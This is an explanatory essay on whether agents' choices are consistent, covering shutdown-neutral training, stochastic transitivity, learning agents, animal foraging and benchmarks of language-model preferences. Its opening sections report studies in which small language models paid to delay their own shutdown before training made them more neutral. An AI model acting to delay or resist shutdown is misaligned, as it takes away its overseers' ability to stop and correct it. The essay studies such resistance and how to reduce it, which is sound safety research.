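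Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and an agent has made three long runs and one short one. On its fifth attempt, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent would do best by alternating, but it can't do that without memory, so its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this reward does both.

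They tested the method in small grids with coins, walls and a button that delays shutdown. *Neutrality* was how evenly the agent spread its choices over the run lengths, with a maximum of 1 for two lengths. *Usefulness* was the share of coins the agent collected out of those available in a run of that length. After training, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.199 on neutrality and 0.936 on usefulness, while agents with the new reward scored 0.995 and 0.900. The designer doesn't need to know m exactly, since neutrality stayed above 0.5 in a test without the correction for m, even when one length offered ten times as much as the other.

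These agents were little more than lookup tables, each trained and tested in a single grid. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. The networks scored about 0.75 on neutrality, and they scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than networks trained with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the networks from overfitting.

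*Towards shutdownable agents* reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 2,048 written tasks with a good and a bad option at each of two lengths. On new tasks of this kind, Qwen's probability of choosing a long run fell from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's from 0.789 to 0.502. In a harder test, which the training had not covered, each model could delay shutdown by giving something up, as in the table above.

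| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Training the models to choose randomly between lengths made them less likely to pay for a longer run, as the theory predicts. But they are still not neutral, because a neutral agent never pays. How safe they are depends on how the developer runs them. If the models always give their most likely answer, they will almost never pay, but if they sample from their probabilities, Qwen will pay in about 30% of cases.

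Llama also became unlikely to delay shutdown when doing so left its score unchanged or raised it at every length. It may have learned a cruder rule, such as not interfering with shutdown. That may be safe enough, but it is weaker evidence for the theory than Qwen's results, which varied roughly as they should with how much delaying shutdown lowered the score.

All of these tests were short exercises. *ShutdownMod* (2026), of which Thornley is a corresponding author, offers a more realistic test, which inserts a shutdown request into a recorded run of an AI agent at work and lets the agent check the request's signature before deciding whether to stop. Running models trained for POST through this test would show whether they stay neutral in longer tasks, where an unfinished job gives them a reason to continue.

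### The price of neutrality and the alternatives

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that training for POST carries a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in return for safety. Suppose a short run yields 2 coins and a long run yields 4. An ordinary agent takes the long run and gets 4, while a neutral agent averages 3. If the long run yields 100 coins, the ordinary agent gets 100 and the neutral agent averages 51. The loss grows without limit as the long run's yield increases. Yet both agents score a perfect 1 on usefulness, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length.

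Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of coins collected would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They avoid that measure because maximising it would require the agent to prefer long runs, which is the preference they want to remove. The loss of usefulness is also smaller if people decide how long the agent runs. A company that wants an agent to work through the night can leave it on, and the agent then has good reason to do the work well. The loss is largest when the agent can see that more time would be valuable but nobody is available to approve it.

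Thorstad also doubts that the tax is necessary. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent would do before anyone asks it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing might do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may well prefer to comply once it hears the request. Thorstad compares this to a dog that prefers to eat something revolting but drops it when told to. Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where training has failed to make an agent care about people's wishes, so this objection does not make it redundant. But the argument for accepting the tax then depends on how likely and how serious that failure would be.

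Designers can also make an agent accept shutdown without leaving gaps in its preferences. Benavoli and colleagues, who want incomplete preferences in an assistant, recommend that for shutdown the agent first compare options by whether they comply with the instruction, and consider its task only to break ties. For any given instruction, this ranking can be complete and transitive, although no finite bonus for compliance can reproduce it for every number of tasks. If complying were worth 100 and each finished task were worth 1, an agent with more than 100 tasks left would do better by refusing. Benavoli and colleagues suggest building this priority into the agent, because a limited set of human choices might not teach it that the instruction outweighs any number of tasks.

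## Choices made with noise or while still learning

In the previous section, a person with two conflicting aims picked diagnostic model f over model g about 84% of the time. Anyone who saw the person choose f once and g once would record a contradiction, although the person had a transitive ranking both times. The same problem arises whenever an observer combines choices from different times. Alpha and beta compare choices that an agent makes on the same data, but an agent that picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday may have learned something in between.

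### Choosing the option that looks worse

An agent that learns from experience sometimes has good reason to pick the option it rates lower. Suppose it chooses between two options every day (a *bandit* problem). Option A always gives a reward of 6. Option B also gives the same reward every day, but the agent doesn't yet know how much. It thinks there is a 30% chance that B's reward is 10 and a 70% chance that it is 2, so it expects only 4.4 from B.

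If it tries B once and then stays with whichever option is better, its expected total over n days is

0.3 · 10n + 0.7 · (2 + 6(n − 1)) = 7.2n − 2.8.

Taking A every day for n days gives a total of 6n. With one or two days left, the agent should take A. With three or more, it should try B first, because it will have enough days left to use what it learns.

Suppose the agent expects to face this choice for ten days, tries B instead of A, and gets 2. An observer then offers it B or C, which it knows yields 5, and it picks C. Offered A or C, it picks A. The observer has now recorded B over A, C over B and A over C, a strict cycle, though the agent made no mistake. The observer could have found out how the agent rated A and B at the start by telling it that its first choice would also be its last.

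An agent's choices can also vary when it has no need to explore. In Melo (2025), *Learning in Random Utility Models via Online Decision Problems*, the agent sees every option's payoff after each round, including those it didn't choose. It adds up each option's past payoffs and chooses with the same probabilities as if it added a random shock to each total and took the highest. In one version, with totals of 12 and 10 and a noise setting of 2, it picks the option with the lower total 27% of the time. Melo proves that the agent's average shortfall from the best single option in hindsight shrinks to zero, even if an adversary sets the payoffs. An agent that always chose the option with the highest total would have no such guarantee, because the adversary could give that option a payoff of zero every round.

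### Learning what to prefer

The bandit agent knows from the start that it wants higher payoffs. Abul Naga and Papi (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set*, model an agent that has to acquire its preferences. They assume four things:

- The agent's comparisons are transitive at every stage.
- It starts out unable to rank any two options.
- Once it ranks one option above another, it never changes its mind.
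- While any pair remains unranked, each stage of learning settles exactly one more.

With n options, such an agent reaches a complete and permanent ranking after n(n − 1)/2 stages, or 45 stages for ten options. Until then, its choices can contradict each other. It might choose A over B while it has no preference between them, then learn to rank B above A and choose B the next time. Together, those two choices violate the weak axiom, although the agent only formed a preference where it had none.

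The conclusion is close to the assumptions. The fourth assumption rules out an agent that stops learning, and Abul Naga and Papi acknowledge that a looser version may leave the agent unable to compare some options at the end. The assumption also restricts the order of learning, because it allows only one new comparison per stage. An agent that ranks A above B can't learn next that B is above C, because transitivity would also give it A above C. It has to learn that A is above C first.

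In the model, any ranking of the options can also be the final one. Abul Naga and Papi count lectures, persuasive marketing and new social norms as occasions for learning, so an agent's final ranking may depend more on advertising than on the options themselves. The model therefore shows how an agent could come to have transitive and complete preferences, but it gives no reason why the agent should have them.

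### A learner that never settles

Learning can also fail to produce a stable ranking even if nothing in the world changes. *Learning to Choose with Categories* (Jehiel and Satpathy, 2026) describes a newcomer to Paris who judges wines by category, such as Bordeaux or Chianti. She scores each category by averaging her experiences with it, and usually picks the available category with the highest score. If she kept a separate score for every wine, she would eventually learn how good each one is, but with categories, her choices determine which wines go into each average.

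Their example of endless cycling has three categories and three equally likely menus:

| Menu | What the categories pay |
|---|---|
| A and B | B pays well |
| B and C | B pays badly, C pays well |
| C alone | C pays badly |

1. Suppose A's score is ahead of B's. The learner rarely picks B from the first menu, so she misses its good payoffs and B's score falls.
2. She now prefers C to B in the second menu. C pays well there, so its score rises.
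3. Since she seldom picks B where it pays badly, her few new experiences of B are mostly good ones, and B's score recovers.
4. She goes back to B and meets its bad payoffs again. B's score falls and A regains the lead.

Jehiel and Satpathy prove that if a learner's choices respond strongly enough to the scores, neither the scores nor the choice probabilities ever converge. Small changes to the payoffs or to the menu probabilities don't stop the cycling, but cycling can't happen with only two categories.

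At every moment the scores are ordinary numbers, so her ranking of the categories is complete and transitive. The ranking keeps changing, but a tester who froze the learner at any point and checked for intransitivity would find none. Watching her for longer may not help much either. Each score averages over all past experience, so new experiences count for less and less, and each round of the cycle takes several times as many choices as the one before. Late in the process, thousands of choices in a row could fit one stable ranking. The categories cause the problem, and dividing them more finely would fix it.

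### Separating noise from preference

Even an agent that has stopped learning may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Let P(a, b) be the probability that it picks a when offered a and b. Psychologists replace transitivity with conditions on these probabilities. For example, weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(a, b) and P(b, c) are both at least 1/2, then P(a, c) is also at least 1/2.

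- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires P(a, c) to be at least 1/2.
- *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires it to be at least the smaller of P(a, b) and P(b, c).
- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires it to be at least the larger of them.

If P(a, b) is 0.7 and P(b, c) is 0.6, then a value of 0.55 for P(a, c) satisfies only the weak condition, 0.65 also satisfies the moderate one, and 0.7 or more satisfies all three. An agent satisfies the strong condition if it has a fixed score for each option and its comparisons are equally noisy for every pair.

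The strong condition is too demanding for an agent that finds some pairs easier to compare than others. Suppose the person choosing between diagnostic models improvises a weight for hospital 1 that averages 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They always pick f over f′, because f′ is worse at both hospitals. They pick f′ over g 63% of the time and f over g 98% of the time. Since they always pick f over f′, the strong condition requires them to pick f over g 100% of the time too, even though they have a transitive ranking whenever they choose.

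Even the weak condition can fail for such an agent. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine an adviser who meets a student three times a week, always at the available place nearest to where she has just taught.

| Day | Nearest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | alumni centre | library | coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library | coffee shop | alumni centre |
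| Friday | coffee shop | alumni centre | library |

She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. Her majority choices form a cycle, as a committee's votes can, even though she ranks the places by distance every time.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different hypothesis, that the agent draws a transitive ranking from some mixture of rankings each time it chooses. This implies that, for any three options,

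P(a, b) + P(b, c) − P(a, c) ≤ 1.

To see why, score any single ranking by adding 1 if a is above b, adding 1 if b is above c, and subtracting 1 if a is above c. If a is above b and b is above c, then by transitivity a is also above c, so no ranking scores more than 1. The left-hand side is the average of these scores over the mixture, so it can't exceed 1 either.

The adviser scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. A colleague who picks a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% and a over c 70% scores 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the limit, although these choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* notes that neither condition implies the other. For forced choices among up to five options, the mixture model requires only these inequalities; larger sets need more conditions.

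The limit can also be written as P(a, b) + P(b, c) + P(c, a) ≤ 2, so a cycle violates the limit only if its three majorities average more than two thirds. The model from the money-pump section chose flat A over B 70 times in 100, B over C 60 times and C over A 55 times. These majorities form a cycle, but their proportions sum to only 1.85, so each of the model's answers could have come from a transitive ranking.

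This test changes the interpretation of a famous experiment by Tversky. In 1969, he screened people for apparent intransitivity, selected eight, and offered them each pair from a set of five gambles 20 times. Regenwetter and colleagues found that the choices of six of the eight fell outside the test's limits, but chance could explain this for five of them. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people and three sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, only two broke the limits significantly, and both came from the same person. Counting cycles would have been misleading, because some people's choices contained more cyclic triples than that person's and still fitted the mixture model.

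However, passing the test is weak evidence of transitivity. An agent that tosses a fair coin for every choice passes. So does an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half the time and has the reverse preferences the other half, because it also chooses each option in a pair 50% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data.

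Other kinds of data suggest that some intransitive choices are not just noise. Youmbi (2024), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*, finds that the spending of British households doesn't fit any mixture of transitive preferences, but does fit a model that drops transitivity. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces intransitive choices in the worm to single sensory neurons, where one option alters the response to another. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, combine response times with choice frequencies to separate intransitive preferences from noise.

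An agent whose choices come from a mixture of rankings can still lose money by trading. A shopping system that drew a new ranking for every offer would keep paying for swaps and later paying to reverse them. A tenant who chose this way would lose money to a letting agency even if each ranking were transitive.

### When intransitive choice is more accurate

In some cases an agent's preferences do form a cycle, and the method that produces them helps the agent do better. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) showed people two streams of bars, side by side, and paid them for picking the stream whose bars were taller on average. They explain the results by *selective integration*, in which the brain compares the two bars at each step and counts the shorter one at only a fraction, 1 − w, of its height. If w is zero, both bars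 count at their full height.

Suppose w is 0.5 and each option has three scores that add up to 6:

| Option | Scores |
|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 1 |
| B | 2, 1, 3 |
| C | 1, 3, 2 |

A wins the first two comparisons against B and loses the third, so A totals 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5 and B totals 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. In the first experiment, which used nine pairs of bars per trial, 28 people showed this pattern. When the averages were equal, 61% to 63% of their choices went to the stream that won more of the individual comparisons.

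Discarding evidence makes choices worse if the only noise is in the evidence itself. But the brain also adds noise later, while it keeps the running totals, and discarding some evidence can then improve choices. Suppose the better option scores 5, 6 and 4 and the worse one scores 4, 5 and 5. The full totals are 15 and 14, while selective integration, which here halves the lower score in each pair, gives 13 and 9.5. If late noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 to the difference between the totals, the chance of a correct choice is 69% with the full totals and 96% with the selective ones.

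The method can also favour the worse option. With scores of 7, 4 and 4 against 4, 5 and 5, it gives totals of 11 and 12, although the true totals are 15 and 14. In simulations, Tsetsos and colleagues found that the gains outweighed such losses when late noise was present, and that the best value of w rose as that noise increased. Among the 93 people in their four experiments, those with more late noise tended to discard more.

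In the last experiment by Tsetsos and colleagues, 21 people chose repeatedly within a single set of three options. Eleven violated weak stochastic transitivity significantly, but only three failed the mixture test. Tsetsos and colleagues argue that the mixture test is too conservative for their purpose, and the arithmetic supports them. Three majorities of 61% to 63% add up to about 1.86, which stays below the test's limit of 2 however often the choices are repeated, so the test can miss a cycle even when a cyclic bias produces it.

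How far this defence applies to machines depends on the source of their noise. Tsetsos and colleagues acknowledge that amplifying both inputs equally could cancel late noise without discarding information, but they assume that this would take more energy than a brain can spare. A computer can add up scores almost exactly, so a designer who wants accurate choices would usually do better to remove the late noise than to compensate for it.

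### Options that carry news about the future

In the examples from biology, intransitive choices arise without late noise. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) shows that an animal can make such choices while maximising its fitness, because the options it doesn't take affect what it can expect later. In particular, an option may act as insurance against a run of bad luck.

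For example, an animal forages for two days and can survive one injury but not two. Surviving is worth as much to it as 50 units of food. The two feeding sites available today will also be available tomorrow.

| Site | Food per day | Chance of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 4 | 50% |
| Safe | 3 | none |
| Middling | 2 | 20% |

The next table gives the value of starting at each site, if the animal makes the best choice on the second day.

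| Sites on offer | Value of starting at each | Best start |
|---|---|---|
| Risky and safe | 57.5 and 57 | risky |
| Safe and middling | 56 and 55 | safe |
| Risky and middling | 52 and 53.6 | middling |

The animal chooses the risky site over the safe one, the safe over the middling, and the middling over the risky. It chooses the risky site when it can switch to the safe one after an injury, but not when it can switch only to the middling one, because an early injury is then much more dangerous. If the animal knew that only the safe site would be open on the second day, the three starts would be worth 57, 56 and 55, and the cycle would disappear.

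Time can have a similar effect. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, which reports later work by McNamara, Houston and Pete Trimmer, describes a small developer who renovates one house at a time. House B may be the better purchase if only A and B are for sale. But A is the better choice if renovating B would take so long that the developer would miss house C.

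As with Sen's tea drinker, a defender of the standard can describe the options more fully. On this description, the animal is choosing between two-day plans, which it ranks by one number. An experimenter can test this, because it predicts that the cycle will vanish when the second day is the same for every pair.

### What to hold fixed, and how often to repeat

Before treating a cycle as a fault, a tester has to keep the agent's knowledge, its state and its expectations about later offers the same for every pair of options. For a language model, the wording and order of the options also have to stay the same. Keeping the agent's knowledge the same means giving no feedback between questions. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that an option's value depends on the chooser's state as well as on the option, so an animal that is hungry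 for one pair and full for the next may look irrational when it isn't. Much of this is easier with software than with animals, because an engineer can restore a saved copy of the agent before every question.

The number of repetitions needed depends on how strong the cycle is and what the tester wants to rule out. The figures below are for three options and one cycle that the tester named in advance. They assume independent answers, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real cycle.

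| How often the agent makes each choice in the cycle | Repetitions per pair to show a majority cycle | Repetitions per pair to rule out a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 240 | impossible |
| 70% | about 60 | about 400 |
| 80% | about 25 | about 25 |

The 20 repetitions in Tversky's design are therefore enough to detect only strong cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that 20 repetitions would reject the mixture model about 77% of the time. But that figure is an average over choice probabilities drawn at random from outside the model's limits, and many of those are far outside. Some cycles will also turn up by chance, because five options allow 20 three-step cycles and ten allow 240. So a tester who searches for cycles needs more data or a joint test of all the inequalities.

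Repeated choices also count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Regenwetter and colleagues put other gambles between the repeated pairs so that people would not remember their earlier answers. A language model that starts each conversation afresh can't remember its earlier answers, but if it always returns its most likely answer, asking the same question 20 times gives 20 identical answers. The tester then knows what the model chooses under that wording, but has to vary the wording to learn whether the cycle comes from the options or from the wording.

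## How consistent the choices of language models are

Estimates of how consistently language models choose vary widely. In one study, fewer than 1% of the triples sampled from the largest models' preferences formed a cycle. In another, smaller models violated Property alpha in up to 65% of cases. The studies tested different models, but much of the gap arises because they counted different things as failures.

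### Spending from a budget

The oldest tests come from the economics of consumer choice. The weak axiom forbids a direct contradiction between two purchases. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) extends this to chains of purchases. Basket x is revealed preferred to basket y if the shopper bought x when y was affordable, or if a chain of such purchases leads from x to y. GARP then requires that, when the shopper bought y, x cost at least as much as the shopper spent. By Afriat's theorem, a list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with the quantity of each good could have produced it.

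The shopper in the earlier example violates GARP. On Monday they bought four loaves and one bottle for 6, when Tuesday's basket would also have cost 6. On Tuesday they bought two of each for 8, when Monday's basket would have cost only 7.

Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* measures how serious such violations are. It shrinks every budget by the same factor e and ignores any alternative that the smaller budget could not cover. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which no violation remains. Suppose milk had cost 1.50 on Monday. The shopper would have spent 5.50 when the other basket cost 5, so Monday's comparison disappears once e falls below 5/5.5, or about 0.91. Tuesday's disappears below 7/8. Removing either comparison ends the contradiction, so the index is the higher of the two values, 0.91.

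With the original prices, the index is 1, a perfect score, even though the shopper violates the axiom. On Monday the alternative cost exactly as much as the basket the shopper bought, so even the smallest budget cut removes the comparison. Andrews points out this flaw and proves that it almost never arises if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range and the agent always spends its whole budget.

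*Money-pump indices* avoid the problem by measuring how much a trader could extract. For a cycle of purchases x₁, x₂, …, each made at prices p₁, p₂, …, the usual formula is

[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + …] / [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + …],

where the last basket in the cycle leads back to the first. For the shopper this is (0 + 1)/(6 + 8), or about 7%. Andrews notes that such an index is positive exactly when GARP fails, but that it can jump. If the shopper had bought a little less milk on Monday and spent 5.99, Tuesday's basket would have been out of reach, and the index would have dropped from 7% to zero.

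Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested GPT-3.5 by having it divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. They ran the test 100 times for each of four pairs of goods: two risky assets, payments now and later, payments to itself and to a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. The model satisfied GARP in 81 to 95 of the 100 runs, depending on the pair. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 for all four pairs, higher than that of people who did the same tasks.

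GPT-3.5 is now mainly of historical interest, but the test's design has two limits that apply to any model. With only two goods, whenever a chain of purchases is contradictory, two of those purchases also contradict each other directly. The test therefore can't detect an agent whose choices conflict only through longer chains, which is what transitivity is meant to exclude. A model can also pass easily without looking at the prices. If it always put 50 points on each good, it would get a perfect score, because a standard utility function produces that behaviour.

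The scores also depended on how the models were prompted. They fell significantly when Chen and colleagues gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the budgets were the same. They also fell when the model had to pick from a list of 11 baskets. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling models to take on a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced their compliance with GARP.

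Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied the same axiom to moral opinions. Each of 39 models answered five questions in 161 rounds, including whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each round, the model chose from a list of 100 combinations of answers, and a rule that worked like a set of prices determined which combinations were available. A model passed if it was more consistent than 95% of simulated random choosers. Seror did not require perfect consistency because a list might leave out a model's favourite combination.

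Seven models passed, though only about two would be expected to pass by chance. One of the seven was a version of Llama 3.2 with only a billion parameters. A model can easily look consistent on this test by staying close to the middle of every scale, and Seror estimated that the seven models' ideal answers lay between 2.2 and 3.06 on a scale from 0 to 5.

### Cycles among pairs

Most studies of language models ask which of two options the model prefers, and the order of the options can decide the result. A model that always picks the first option will choose A from "A or B", B from "B or C" and C from "C or A", which is a strict cycle. If the tester writes the last question as "A or C", the same model appears to rank the options consistently. Asking every question in both orders and pooling the answers makes every pair a tie, which hides the model's bias toward the first option.

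In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested whether ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 make transitive choices. They gave the models five sets of gambles, three of them based on Tversky's 1969 experiment. Each model saw each pair of gambles in six formats, in both orders and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices. For each model, set and format, the researchers compared two probabilistic versions of transitivity (weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings) with a statistical model that allowed any pattern of choices.

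Of the 600 comparisons, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture of rankings. All 11 came from chat-tuned models, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations or follow instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 came from questions that gave probabilities as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize.

Song and colleagues suggest that the additional training may have caused the violations. It may also have made them possible to detect. The researchers pooled the answers from both orders of each pair, so a base model that chose by position alone would have chosen each gamble half the time and passed both tests. A model can fail only if it has fairly strong preferences. As in Tversky's design, 20 answers per pair could reveal only strong cycles.

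Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Utility Engineering* that language models develop coherent values as they get larger. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and the largest models had cycles in less than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. Choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

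A model can easily have a low rate of cycles when the options are varied. Suppose it sorts the 500 outcomes into ten bands of 50, always prefers a higher band to a lower one, and chooses at random within a band. Only triples inside a single band can form a cycle, so the rate is about 0.24%, even though the model has no ranking within any band. Random triples from a varied list mostly contain easy comparisons, whereas Tversky chose his gambles to make neighbouring options hard to tell apart. Even a rate of 1% would leave about 207,000 cycles among the 20.7 million possible triples, giving a trader many to exploit.

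*Aligning with Logic* (2024) measured how often a model's choices within a set of options were free of cycles, and found that this tended to be less common in larger sets. We should expect this even if the model is no worse at comparing any particular pair, because larger sets contain more triples. Ten options contain 120 triples, so if each triple independently had a 1% chance of being cyclic, only about 30% of such sets would be free of cycles.

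### One noisy ranking or several

Mazeika and colleagues treat the remaining contradictions as noise. In their statistical model, each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average, by an amount specific to that outcome, and the language model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests a simpler version, in which the noise has the same distribution for every option. Seven open models compared 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, 50 American cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. Each model compared every pair in four wordings and both orders.

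Even with the wording and order held fixed, the violations were too large for that kind of noise to explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The formal test, however, uses strong stochastic transitivity, which an agent with a single ranking can violate if the utilities of some options vary more than others. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. The agent picks the first over the second 92% of the time, but the first over the third only 65% of the time. The statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues used allows this pattern, so an agent that fails the test may still fit their model.

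Predicting held-out answers gives better evidence that some models draw on several rankings. The researchers fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to part of the data and used it to predict the answers to pairs they had left out. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. But one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on the dilemmas, the cities and the half-lives, while about three were needed to fit its answers about jokes. The researchers acknowledge that noise affecting several options at once could look like a mixture.

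### Improving one option step by step

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that fitting a ranking to a fixed list of choices proves little. They argue that a model that really prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the list Mazeika and colleagues used and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, varying one feature. People revised some of these sets and GPT-5.5 screened them, leaving 100.

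The researchers then had each model compare each of the seven versions with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times each, with the order reversed half the time. This gives 3,000 curves per model. Each curve shows how often an option beats one of the fixed outcomes as the option improves, and it passes only if it never falls. The table shows the six models tested both with and without *reasoning*, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

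| Model | Curves that never fall, without and with reasoning | Curves with a significant trend, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3%, 58.2% | 86.1%, 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1%, 74.3% | 82.3%, 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3%, 58.6% | 77.2%, 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9%, 74.0% | 89.6%, 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0%, 80.1% | 63.5%, 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5%, 70.7% | 79.1%, 75.8% |

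Misunderstanding the ladders can't explain the failures. When GPT-5.4 Standard compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it picked the better one 99% of the time, but its choices contradicted this order once an outside option was involved.

Whether the failures amount to incoherence depends on how large the dips are. If a model's true chance of choosing the option rose evenly from 20% to 80% over the seven steps, and its answers were independent, at least seven in ten curves would contain a dip by luck. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this noise by setting the models to give their most likely answer each time. But this makes the 20 trials close to two questions, one for each order, asked ten times each. If a model picks the option in both orders at one step and in only one order at the next, the curve falls from 100% to 50% because of the order.

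Three further checks in the paper show that the models respond to the improvements, so the curves are not pure noise. The best-fitting curve that never falls explains 93% of the variation on average. A trend test is significant for 77% of curves. A formula that uses each option's step predicts held-out choices much better than one with the steps shuffled. The dips themselves could still be noise, and the 93% figure suggests that many are small. A dip produces a majority cycle only if it takes the win rate from above 50% to below it.

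The pass mark also has odd effects at both extremes. The base version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest score, 10.1%, although its curves were among the closest to a steady rise. The researchers scored this model by its exact probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted against it. A completely flat curve passes, because a model's choices are consistent if it rejects an option at all seven steps. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest, had notably flat average curves.

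In all six models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a significant trend. Some of the extra passes with reasoning may therefore be flat curves, produced by models that stopped responding to the improvements rather than tracked them better. A fairer score would count only dips too large to be noise and report flat curves separately.

### Changing the list of options

The tests described so far compare answers about pairs, whereas alpha and beta concern choices from menus. Upadhyay's *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* tested both properties directly. Four small open models recommended films in scenarios built from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They violated alpha in 37–65% of cases, beta in 4–6% and transitivity in 5–13%.

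Upadhyay also tested *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that a third option should not affect the choice between two others, and found violations in 30–59% of cases. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies the principle to probabilistic choices, where it requires the odds of choosing a over b to stay the same whatever else is available. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) had already found that adding or removing irrelevant options significantly changed the preferences of leading models of the time.

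The low figure for beta may be weak evidence that the models are consistent, because a recommender that usually names one film has few chances to violate beta. The figure for alpha is more striking, and Sen's examples don't justify these violations, because a list that a researcher has shortened for a test gives the model no new information about the viewer.

The raw percentages are hard to compare across tests because random choice produces very different failure rates:

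| What counts as a failure | Observed rate | Rate for random choice |
|---|---|---|
| A cycle among three varied outcomes (Mazeika and colleagues) | under 1% in the largest models | 25% |
| A cycle among three films (Upadhyay) | 5–13% | 25% |
| A film chosen from a long list but not from a shorter one (Upadhyay) | 37–65% | 50% if the shorter list has two films, 67% if it has three |
| A seven-step curve with a dip (Ajayi and colleagues) | 20–75%, leaving out the base model | over 99% |
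| Substantial evidence against a mixture of rankings (Song and colleagues) | 10 of 300 tests | close to zero |

The film recommenders were therefore much more consistent than chance when comparing pairs, but may have been little better than chance when the length of the list changed. As with Schenone's fruit shopper, a developer who tested only pairs would miss the larger problem. The last row differs from the others because random answers fit a mixture of rankings perfectly.

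### Lotteries and prices

Some researchers test for more than a ranking. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four axioms that together imply that an agent maximises expected utility. Besides completeness and transitivity, these are:

- *Continuity*, which requires some mixture of a better and a worse option to be exactly as good as the option between them. The researchers offered $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of the $30 in steps of 5 points. A model should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
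- *Independence*, which requires a preference between two lotteries to survive mixing both with the same third lottery.

Models that reasoned before answering were more likely to satisfy the axioms consistently than those that did not. But in the tests of continuity and independence, the models were instructed to maximise their money. Passing those tests depends on calculating expected values correctly, so the improvement may be partly due to better arithmetic. It doesn't show that the models have stable preferences when nobody gives them a goal.

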